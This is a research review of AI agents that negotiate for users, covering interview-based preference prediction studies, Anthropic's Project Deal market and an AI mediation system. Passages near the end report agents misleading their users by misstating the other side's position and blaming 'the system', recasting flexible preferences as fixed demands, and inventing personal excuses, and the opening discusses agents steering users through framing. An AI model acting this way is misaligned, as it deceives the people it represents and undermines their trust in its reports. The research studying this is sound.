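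A negotiating agent has similar opportunities. Suppose it is helping an employee decide whether a four-day week is worth a fifth of her salary. It could truthfully describe her free Fridays or her smaller pension. If its goal is a quick agreement, it can emphasise whichever makes her more likely to accept the employer's offer. It can also choose whether to ask her to name a price or pick an option, which may change her answer even if she hears the same facts.

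The motive matters, but an agent with no interest in the outcome can still influence a user by accident. As a check, the agent can ask about important preferences in two ways and show the user any contradiction so that she can resolve it herself. To measure how much the interview itself affects people, developers can randomize the order of examples and explanations and see whether similar users end up wanting different things. They can also compare users' priorities before and after the interview, as researchers did in a study of a roommate dispute described in a later section.

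An agent has to choose what to mention, and that choice influences the user. It cannot avoid this by telling her everything, because CoShop's clothing catalogue alone has 77 features and a real shopper would stop reading long before the end. She also cannot easily object to an omission she doesn't know about. The agent could tell her how it chose, for example by saying that it has explained the terms that differ most between the two offers, and let her ask about the rest.

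## What a one-hour AI interview predicts about a person's decisions

An agent would not have to choose its questions so carefully if a language model could infer a user's other preferences from an hour or two of her talking about her life. Several research groups have tested this with real people. An AI interviews a person, a language model uses the transcript to predict her answers to new questions, and the researchers compare the predictions with her actual answers.

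### Survey answers after a two-hour interview

The best evidence for long interviews comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,052 American adults. The current version uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to make its predictions.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. To avoid tailoring the questions to what they wanted to predict, Park and colleagues used a script that other researchers had written for the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. The script starts with the participant's life story and then covers subjects such as work, family, race and politics. The interviewer composed a follow-up question when an answer seemed incomplete, an average of 82 times per interview.

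Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Their survey answers matched their earlier ones 79.5% of the time, which gives a benchmark for how well anyone could expect to predict those answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
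|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The participant's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |

The interview closed half of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently participants repeated their own answers. A paragraph that participants wrote unaided closed almost none of it. The model did just as well with answers to ordinary survey questions, which the median participant finished in 55 minutes. Combining the two helped because interviews better predicted people's backgrounds, work and religion, while survey answers better predicted their attitudes.

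The model probably didn't need the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, accuracy was 68.7%, so the model was mostly using the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

Results for personality were similar. The correlation between predicted and actual trait scores was 0.73 with demographics and 0.83 with the interview. Participants' own scores correlated at 0.95 between their two tests. After collecting the data, Park and two of his co-authors founded a company that develops such simulations.

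### Choices with real money

The economic games are closer to negotiation than the survey is. In one, a player decides how to split a sum of money with someone else. In others, players decide whether to trust a partner with money or whether to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone.

Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far off the predictions were. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The model's error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined, and these differences were not significant. The interviews did not help the model predict these choices, even though the choices were fairly stable. When participants chose again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21.

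The model's simulated players came closer than real players to choosing the options that would earn them the most money, and the interviews did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A user could likewise sincerely tell her agent that she cares about fairness without indicating how much money she would give up for it.

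### Twenty-five dilemmas

In *Adaptive Interviewing for Persona Simulation in LLMs*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether an interview helps a model predict a person's decisions. Their 46 participants lived in North America and China, and most were in their twenties. Each had a typed interview of about an hour with an AI. It began with ten open questions on subjects such as priorities, fears, stress, relationships and conflicts between values. The AI then asked adaptive follow-up questions about anything in the person's answers that seemed unclear or especially revealing.

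Participants also took personality tests and answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans, how to divide money, and what to do with a suspect when the evidence is weak. Seventeen questions were multiple choice, seven used a rating scale, and one was a ranking. GPT-5 then predicted each participant's answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
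|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten opening questions | 39.5% |
| The whole transcript | 40.0% |
| A summary of the transcript | 38.8% |
| The participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

With the whole transcript, GPT-5 gave on average one more correct answer for every five participants than it did without it. Always predicting the most common answer, without using the interviews, would have done slightly better. On the rating questions, the transcript made some predictions worse. GPT-5 came within one point of the participant's rating 81% of the time without the transcript and 68% of the time with it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro gained nothing from the interviews.

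The adaptive follow-ups did not help either. Su and colleagues also asked 26 of the participants four fixed follow-up questions. Accuracy for this group was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups, 39.4% with the fixed ones and 39.1% with neither. Adaptive questions gave better predictions for 12 people and fixed questions for 14.

GPT-5's multiple-choice predictions were right more often when it cited a follow-up answer as evidence than when it cited only the opening answers (44.5% against 39.7%). A simple explanation is that it tended to cite follow-ups on dilemmas that were easier to predict anyway. On the same two sets of predictions, guessing the most common answer would have been right 47.5% and 40.2% of the time. An earlier version of the study, with only 20 participants, had found the same pattern and suggested instead that follow-ups helped when GPT-5 used them.

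### Searching the transcripts for evidence

GPT-5 might have failed because it misread the transcripts or because the transcripts lacked the necessary information. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts in two ways to find out which.

In the blind audit, the auditor checked each participant's transcript against each of the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas (782 cases) for anything that favoured one of the options, without knowing how the participant had answered. When it found evidence, it recorded which option the evidence favoured and rated its strength. It found some evidence in 404 cases, or just over half. In 287 of these, the evidence was only an indirect sign of the person's disposition. In 108, it was a value or habit that clearly applied. The participant had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine cases.

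Even when it found evidence, the option that evidence favoured was the participant's real choice only about 35% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right more often. GPT-5's predictions were right in 43% of the cases with evidence and 41% of those without.

In the informed audit, the auditor examined GPT-5's 453 wrong answers on these dilemmas, knowing what the participant had chosen. It first checked whether anything in the transcript distinguished that choice from the alternatives. If nothing did, it recorded an "elicitation gap", meaning the interview had not brought out the information needed to predict the choice. Otherwise, it decided whether GPT-5 had overlooked the evidence, failed to put it together or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

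The auditor found an elicitation gap in 85% of the errors. A second auditor, a model from a different company, found one in 90%. Someone who already knows the answer can easily find remarks that seem to point to it, so hindsight should have lowered these figures. But both auditors were language models and may have missed hints that a friend of the participant would have noticed.

A better interview might not have corrected all of these errors. Su and colleagues included five pairs of questions that asked about the same issue in different ways, and on average only 33% of participants took the same stance on both questions in a pair. Perhaps the paired questions seemed less alike to participants than to the researchers, or perhaps people formed a new opinion each time, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences would suggest. Participants did not repeat the dilemmas two weeks later, so it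 is unclear how far above 40% a perfect interviewer could have scored.

### The friend who keeps cancelling

An interview can reveal a person's values without revealing how she would act on them. For the dilemma about the unreliable friend, GPT-5 correctly predicted 39% of participants' answers with no information and 43% with the transcript. The interview had covered relationships and boundaries, so a participant might have said that she values loyalty and dislikes confrontation. But someone with those values might talk gently to the friend, or say nothing and stop making plans.

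A more useful question would have been "Think of the last friend who let you down more than once. What did you do after the second time?" Her answer would describe a decision of the same kind, including when her patience ran out. The interviewer could then change a detail, such as by asking whether she would have done the same if the friend had been ill. But an interviewer has to know that unreliable friends will matter. Su and colleagues' interviewer did not know which dilemmas would follow, whereas an agent preparing for a negotiation usually knows at least its subject.

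In a few errors, GPT-5 had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The first auditor found 31 such errors, and they followed a pattern. GPT-5 predicted that people would repair a friendship when they preferred to withdraw, follow legal procedure strictly when they were more cautious about releasing a suspect, and look for a way to honour every obligation when they just picked one.

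### Knowing someone's type but not their choice

The adaptive follow-ups raised GPT-5's accuracy on the dilemmas by only half a percentage point, but they helped it identify personality types. Participants had reported their type on the Myers-Briggs indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. One of GPT-5's two best guesses was right for 33% of participants when it had only the ten opening answers, and for 54% when it also had the follow-ups.

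A personality type summarises how someone tends to behave across many situations, so almost any story they tell gives some evidence of it. A single decision also depends on the details of the situation, and a model given only their general tendencies has to guess how they would weigh those details. An agent could describe its user in a way that the user and their friends would recognise, but still fail to predict whether the user would accept a particular offer.

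However, follow-ups made almost no difference to predictions of the Big Five personality traits, which Park and colleagues also measured. With 46 participants, the true gain on Myers-Briggs types could be anywhere from 4 to 39 percentage points. In the group that answered both kinds of follow-up, GPT-5 identified 17 of 26 types with the adaptive questions and 12 with the fixed ones. That difference is too small to show that the gain came from adapting the questions.

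### Why the two studies differ

Park and colleagues' 69% and Su and colleagues' 40% are not directly comparable, because questions differ in how many options they offer and how much people agree on the answer. But both studies report how often always guessing the most common answer would be right. Predictions from Park and colleagues' interviews beat that baseline by ten percentage points, while predictions from Su and colleagues' transcripts did not beat it.

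Sample size does not explain this. Su and colleagues estimated that predictions made with the transcript were 0.8 percentage points better than predictions made with no information, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 4.1. They could have missed a small benefit, but a ten-point gain would have been obvious. Interview length probably does not explain it either, since Park and colleagues' model did nearly as well with a fifth of each transcript, and Su and colleagues' longer transcripts gave no better predictions than shorter ones.

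The content of the interviews probably matters more. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Park and colleagues' interview covered many of the same topics as their survey, such as political views and family background. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Even so, participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and said enough for a reader to infer the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work.

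The stated answers alone cannot account for the whole ten-point improvement. If the model got all of them right, and the most common answer would have been right as often for these questions as for the others, they would add about four points to the baseline. The other six would have to come from inference. Su and colleagues' model had much less to infer from, since their blind auditor found explicit statements in only about one case in a hundred.

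In Park and colleagues' study, interviews improved predictions of people's attitudes but not of the same people's choices in the games. The result for the games agrees with Su and colleagues' results for the dilemmas. Choices may be inherently harder to predict from an interview, or these interviews may have asked too little about similar choices. Interviewing people about how they have shared money in the past, then having them play the same games, would help to show which explanation is right.

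### Adaptive interviews and fixed questionnaires

Park and colleagues did not compare their interviewer with a fixed set of questions, so their study can't show whether the follow-up questions helped. Deng and colleagues made this comparison in a preregistered experiment with a company that sells windows and doors. They randomly assigned homeowners to an adaptive AI interview (139 people) or to fixed questions on the same topics (154 people). Both groups answered aloud.

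People spoke to the adaptive interviewer for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 for the fixed questions, and enjoyed it just as much. Deng and colleagues then listed the distinct customer needs that came up, such as lower energy bills or confidence in the installers. They found 238 in the adaptive interviews and 188 in the fixed-question ones. Professional human interviewers also spoke to 24 people and uncovered 109 needs, about as many as the AI did in the same number of interviews, but each human interview cost roughly five times as much.

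The extra detail did not improve predictions. A language model used each person's answers to predict how they would rate two mailshots and two commercials, and how they would rank some of the company's marketing claims:

| Information about the participant | Average error on a five-point rating | Pairs of claims ranked in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only (fixed-question group) | 1.10 points | 63% |
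| Fixed questions added | 1.03 points | 67% |
| Demographics only (adaptive group) | 1.08 points | 66% |
| Adaptive interview added | 1.03 points | 67% |

Even the small improvements over demographics may not come entirely from the interviews, because the model also received participants' answers to questionnaires about traits such as price consciousness. The fixed questions were also thorough, so follow-ups had less to add than they would after a vague question. For instance, the question about replacing windows asked people what prompted them, what they researched, who was involved and how they narrowed down the options.

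Deng and colleagues also compared participants' explanations of their reactions with the model's. Predictions were more accurate when the participant's reasons had already come up in the interview, but accuracy was more strongly linked to how closely the model's reasoning resembled the participant's. People often reacted quickly to an advertisement, while the model deliberated about it. Missing information may therefore explain only part of the model's errors, though it also makes it harder for the model to reason as the person does.

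### Asking about the decision itself

A much shorter interview can help if its questions are close to the decision. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants judged cases that GPT-4 made up, others answered yes-or-no questions, and others answered open questions. Another group wrote a paragraph explaining their views instead of being interviewed. About 30 people used each method, and all then judged a new set of situations.

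All three kinds of questioning improved GPT-4's predictions compared with having no information. Five minutes of questions about stealing bread therefore improved predictions, while Su and colleagues' hour-long interview about character did not. The questions concerned the same act as the test, and GPT-4 could vary the circumstances that might change someone's mind. It asked one participant about stealing from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant approved, but added a condition the question had not mentioned, that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong.

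In this part of the study, questioning was not significantly better than the written paragraph, but with groups of 30 the study could easily have missed a modest difference. People may also know what to write when they are asked about a single, narrow question. Questioning was more useful in a separate task about which email addresses look valid, because people misjudged their own rules. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

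Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed people's views. For each test situation, about the same proportion of people approved whether they had been questioned by GPT-4 or had written a paragraph. This suggests that the questioning did not push people's views in one general direction. But the comparison would miss changes that cancel out, with some people becoming stricter and others more lenient, and writing a paragraph could also have influenced people. Su and colleagues could not check for this because everyone in their study was interviewed before seeing the dilemmas.

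### Predicting which trade a user would accept

Suppose an employer offers the job seeker from the earlier examples a four-day week for a fifth less pay. Her agent has the transcript of an hour-long interview in which she said she is close to her family, worries about money and dislikes conflict. A language model could use these remarks to argue either that she would accept or that she would refuse.

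The agent's argument could quote the job seeker accurately even if the interview did not improve its prediction. When Su and colleagues checked the passages that DeepSeek's model had cited as evidence, 97% appeared word for word in the transcripts, yet the model predicted no better than it did without the interviews. Choice blindness suggests that the job seeker might find such an argument convincing whichever option it favored. A more informative check is to run the agent again without the transcript. If it makes the same recommendation, it may be relying on assumptions about people in general.

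Those assumptions could lose her money or a deal. An agent that predicts people will keep the peace, as GPT-5 did with the unreliable friend, might accept a compromise she would have turned down. One that predicts people will maximise their earnings, as Claude did in the economic games, might reject an offer she would have taken because it seemed fair. Giving the agent a longer record of her conversations may not solve the problem. A member of Su's team asked an assistant with months of memory of their conversations to predict the researcher's own answers to the dilemmas. It got 39% right, while GPT-5 got 50% right with no information about the researcher and 63% with the interview. This result comes from only one person, but it is a reason to test such an assistant before relying on it.

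The interview is more useful for finding out what to negotiate about. Deng and colleagues' adaptive interviews brought up needs that the fixed questions missed, and a need can't become part of a deal if nobody mentions it. Once the agent knows that time with her family matters to the job seeker, it can ask whether she would take the four-day week for a tenth less pay, or for a fifth less. It can also ask whether she has ever given up pay for time, and whether she would do it again.

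A user's response to one offer can help predict their response to the next. Deng and colleagues' model predicted a participant's ratings of an advertisement more accurately when it was given the participant's reaction to a similar one. Similarly, Ellis and Huang found that two well-chosen lottery choices were as informative as a written instruction.

The agent will probably also need to check important offers with her. An hour of conversation about her character may leave it almost as unsure about the four-day week as before, so by Baarslag and Gerding's reasoning, asking her directly could still be worth the interruption.

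## Project Deal: short interviews before AI agents traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents could not check offers with their users. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who had belongings they were willing to let an AI sell. Each participant started with a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out as a gift card after the experiment, adjusted for what the participant's agent had bought and sold.

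Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts. The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software picked agents in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

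Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants did not learn which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

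### What the interviews captured

The interviews worked best for selling. People know what they own, and they could tell the interviewer both an asking price and the lowest price they would accept. Negotiators normally hide their lowest price, but these participants were giving it to an agent that worked only for them.

Buying was harder to prepare for, because participants had to describe what they wanted before seeing the more than 500 listings. Few people would think to ask for 19 ping-pong balls, which one agent bought after its user told it to buy itself a present for under $5. The agents never went back to their users, so someone who would have wanted an item on seeing it had no chance to say so.

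Participants could also ask for things unrelated to price. One wanted colleagues to see them as nice, not as a haggler. Another, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the interviewer asked how dramatic it should be. The agent stayed in character throughout. In one of the all-Opus markets, it advertised for any kind of bike, said it would even take a unicycle, and paid $65 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. Asking where Rowan planned to ride would have helped the agent more than asking how dramatic the cowboy should be.

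Agents sometimes made things up when they lacked information. While arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was imitating a person chatting online.

### The snowboard

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had inferred his preferences so accurately from so little information. If he chose the first board himself, the agent correctly predicted his taste.

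But he had little use for a second one. An item's value to someone depends on what they already have, and the agent seems to have known his tastes but not that he already owned the same snowboard. Hardly anyone would think to tell an interviewer that they don't want another copy of their own snowboard. The interviewer could have asked what he already had, but showing him the listing before buying would have been simpler, because he would have spotted the problem at once.

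The match is also weak evidence that the agent understood him. With 69 agents choosing among hundreds of items, some striking coincidences were likely, and people remember those. If he mentioned snowboarding in the interview, the agent may have just searched the listings for a snowboard.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants told their agents to be aggressive. One asked for an agent that would negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interview transcripts to identify these participants, then compared their results with everyone else's.

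Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which was not significant either.

The adjustment for asking prices makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic was right to make it if aggressive sellers simply owned better things, but a high asking price is also a way of bargaining hard. A seller who asks $50 for a $25 lamp has already given the agent an aggressive strategy, and the adjustment would hide its effect. The result therefore shows only that telling an agent to be tough added little to the prices a user had already set. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that concrete requests are more useful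 than general priorities.

Toughness may not be a good strategy for these agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

### What satisfaction shows

The choice of model affected results more clearly than the instruction to be aggressive did. In the two mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than participants with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Rowan's agent paid only $38 for the folding bike when Haiku was selling it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a similar pattern from another study, in which weaker seller agents lost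 up to 14% in profit.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant fair to both. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant.

Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had produced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three even if people had no preference between the models' work. Reaching the usual standard of statistical significance would have required a split of at least 20 to 8, so participants may have had a moderate preference for Opus that the survey was too small to detect.

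Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents might lose out without noticing. That is plausible, especially when the sums are small. Participants took part in about five deals each in the real market, so at these rates a weaker agent would cost its user roughly $14 through worse prices, out of a budget that was a gift. Few people know what a broken folding bike is worth, so either $38 or $65 could seem fair.

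But the 11 people who preferred Haiku's bundle may have been right. They were ranking sets of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer overpaying by $3 for a book they wanted to getting a bargain on a lamp. Prices show how well an agent haggled, but not whether it bought the right things, and Opus's extra deals were an advantage only if its users wanted them.

Satisfaction is a weak test of whether the agent chose well, because people can judge only what they see. A participant might have loved a guitar that was for sale, but if the interview never covered music, her agent would not look for one. She could be happy with the books it bought instead and never know about the guitar. She might also be pleased for reasons unrelated to her preferences, such as clearing out a cupboard or enjoying an agent's cowboy persona. And if people can defend choosing a face they did not choose, they can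 probably find something to like in a bundle chosen for them.

The participants were also unusually likely to be pleased, because they had volunteered to let an AI trade for them and worked for the company that made it. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. Anthropic reports that 46% would pay for a similar service, but the figure for the general public could be much lower.

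A stronger test would show each participant two bundles of similar cost, one bought by their own agent and one by a colleague's, without saying which was which. If participants liked their colleagues' bundles just as much, the agents would have learned little about individual taste from the interviews.

### The same goal, different instructions

Project Deal's participants wanted different things, so a poor result could reflect an unusual preference, a poor instruction or a poor negotiator. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra ruled out unusual preferences by giving everyone the same goal.

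Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between those prices gave the two sides $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses the more of that $4,000 their agents won. They saw examples of good and bad prompts and could test their own in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

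These agents had the same aim and the same underlying technology, but their results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale themselves. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17% of the variation, while the text of the prompts, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions* reports that users' gender and personality helped to predict results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people, although the agents had no information about their users beyond the prompts.

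The experiment fixed what participants wanted from the sale, so these differences reflect how participants thought a negotiation should go and how well they could explain it to a machine, a skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency. Treating an agent's choices as its user's revealed preferences would therefore be misleading. If an agent settles for a small share of the $4,000, its user may seem to care little about money when they only wrote a timid prompt.

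Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with that of Imas and colleagues, who found that prompts mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. In Project Deal, the model mattered and the instruction to be aggressive did not. But Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues measured the effect of the whole text, which could include opening prices, limits and a plan for conceding. Project Deal's users also influenced prices when they named figures.

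The interviews may also have narrowed the gap between users. Participants in the study by Imas and colleagues had to write a strategy themselves, and previous experiments have shown that people struggle to write good instructions. In Project Deal, one interviewer asked everyone similar questions, and Anthropic turned the answers into prompts. If this made the prompts more alike, interviewing could protect people who are bad at instructing machines. An experiment could test this by interviewing half the participants, giving the other half an empty text box, and comparing how widely results varied in each group.

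### Advice or delegation

Project Deal gave its agents complete control, which many people may not want. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let 243 people try three kinds of AI help in a trading game. An adviser suggested each move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not change it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

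The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players hold coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain when the second buys them from the first with green chips. Groups of people playing without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain.

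| Type of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's total gain (percentage points of the maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | – |

The adviser was the most popular option, though fewer than half of the players chose it. Many of them said they liked keeping control. Groups earned most when delegates were available, but the evidence is only suggestive. The gain was no longer significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment.

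Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the lack of a "human filter". Players with an adviser often ignored it, and they edited 29% of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach kept their original decision to accept or refuse an offer 96% of the time.

Their figures only partly fit this explanation. Accepted trades that began with the AI's help created almost as much value with an adviser as with a delegate. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed without help, which created 16% more value in games with delegates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved the market for everyone, but concede that good negotiators may have preferred to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate. Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and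 waiting for the AI took about ten of them, which left less time to consider its advice.

The game also favoured delegation, because the experiment assigned the players' preferences and the AI knew exactly what every chip was worth to its user. A player who overruled it was seldom correcting a mistake about her preferences, whereas the snowboarder could have corrected one. A person who reviews an agent's decisions may reject good trades out of caution, but she can also reject things she doesn't want, and the balance depends on how much the agent already knows about her.

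Some edits may have expressed preferences that the game did not count. Players without AI tended to offer equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but often miss possible gains. Zhu and colleagues note that such offers help build trust between people who will deal with each other again. The Project Deal participant who did not want colleagues to see them as a haggler might have made the same edits.

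### Keeping the user present

An agent can also consult its user while it bargains. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the basic version, the agent received a full written description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other version, it had to learn those preferences by talking to the user. It could consult the user at any time and needed the user's approval for the final deal.

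Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. One answered every message with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The other talked normally at the start, as in Project Deal's interviews, then became passive.

| User's involvement | Change in payout compared with no user | Negotiations in which the agent misled or unduly pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% |
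| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

An opening conversation therefore produced about half of the benefit of an active user. The agents working alone already had a complete description of their users' preferences, so the others did better by bargaining harder, not by knowing more. Agents with an active user made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and usually conceded less each time. Payouts rose by 36% in a game about the price of a single item and by 26% in one about splitting $100, but did not change significantly in the two games where players divided several goods they valued differently and where finding joint gains mattered most.

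Agents with a user also presented flexible preferences as fixed demands more often, in 17% of negotiations compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but her agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Such tactics had little connection with better payouts.

Agents most often misled their users by misreporting the negotiation. One agent told its user that the other side would not lower its price, although the other side had never said so. Another promised a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and blamed "the system". The rate ranged from 50% of negotiations with Claude Haiku 4.5 to under 2% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Real users might provoke more or less of this than simulated ones, but a user who hears about a deal only from her agent may be satisfied with a deal that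 differs from the one the agent made.

Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise between advice and delegation, in which the agent acts on its own but holds each deal briefly so the user can veto it. This would have given the snowboarder a chance to cancel his purchase. Given what Pan and colleagues found, the user should see the original listing and the other side's actual offer, not just the agent's summary of them.

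## A roommate dispute: an AI interviewer compared with human mediators

Project Deal's agents bargained for their users, whereas the parties in mediation negotiate for themselves. An AI can still interview each party privately before they meet, a step mediators call pre-mediation. The mediator asks what the party wants and why, what they could give up, and how the others are likely to see the dispute. This gives the party time to think, and they may tell the mediator things they would not say in front of an opponent.

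Mediators often skip substantive conversations before the first session. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 mediators by Roselle Wissler and A. Hinshaw, 34% did so in civil cases and 61% in family cases. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI system to hold these conversations and compared it with professional mediators.

### The four parts of the system

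Each part of the system is a separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its own instructions.

The first part talks with the user in eight phases: building rapport, exploring preferences, setting priorities and trade-offs, imagining the other side's view, handling emotion, building confidence, discussing principles and relationships, and closing. Its instructions are to keep messages as short as texts, ask one question at a time and not offer solutions.

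The second part predicts how the user would rate 11 things on a scale from 1 to 5, such as how much each issue matters to her and how much she trusts the mediator. The first part uses these predictions to decide what to say next.

The third part, a critic, reads each message before the user sees it. It either approves the message or sends it back with a reason, for example that it contains two questions or repeats an earlier one.

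When the conversation ends, the fourth part writes a one-page report for the human mediator who will run the joint session. The report ranks the user's priorities, separates her fixed points from her flexible ones and suggests compromises to explore. Bergen and Kraus intend the system to support mediators and warn that a summary could misrepresent a party's interests if no human checks it.

In a sample exchange, a user says she doesn't want to dust or vacuum. The AI calls this reasonable and advises her to pair her refusal with an offer to do a chore she is willing to do. When she worries that her roommates will think she is avoiding work, the AI suggests that she raise the concern herself. The advice is sensible, but the AI had been instructed not to offer solutions. A question such as "What is it about dusting?" might have revealed an allergy.

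### Thirty-eight students and two imaginary roommates

In the scenario, three roommates have to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. Each participant played one roommate, and the other two were fictional, with preferences that left room for trades. One liked cleaning the bathroom, needed strict quiet hours and wanted guests no more than once a week. The other preferred to clean the kitchen, was flexible about noise except during exams and was happy with guests several days a week. Like a mediator who has met only one party, the AI knew nothing about the two fictional roommates, so it could not find the trades itself.

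In Study 1, 20 students talked with the AI and 18 with a human mediator, for 8 to 10 minutes each. They answered a survey before and after, on five-point scales. The average changes were as follows, with an asterisk where the change was statistically significant:

| Survey item | AI | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | +0.67* | +0.64* |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | +0.80* | +0.73* |
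| Confidence in negotiating | +0.34 | +0.91* |
| Readiness to stay true to one's principles | +0.47* | +0.18 |
| Readiness to handle frustration | +0.60* | +0.45 |

Bergen and Kraus conclude that the two kinds of preparation were broadly comparable. But they tested each group's change separately and did not test whether the groups differed. With so few participants, they could have missed quite a large difference. Neither group became significantly more willing to see the other side's point of view, which is one of the main purposes of pre-mediation.

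Some participants' answers may be missing from the survey results, which would make the groups even smaller than they appear. If 20 people each choose a whole number from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, but several of the published averages for the AI group, such as 3.47, are not. All of that group's averages are consistent with 15 respondents, and all of the human group's are consistent with 11.

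### What the AI predicted

In Bergen and Kraus's study, the AI predicted people more accurately than the mediators did, with a root mean square error of 0.61 points against their 0.95. This measure is the square root of the average squared error. If every prediction had been either exactly right or one point off, an error of 0.61 would mean that 37% were off, and an error of 0.95 would mean that 90% were.

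Eight of the 11 predictions were about the participant's state of mind, although Bergen and Kraus call the task preference inference. These eight covered frustration, trust in the mediator, confidence in the outcome, readiness for a balanced outcome, confidence in negotiating, readiness to stay true to principles, understanding of others' perspectives, and concern for the relationship. The other three were about the importance of chores, guests and quiet hours.

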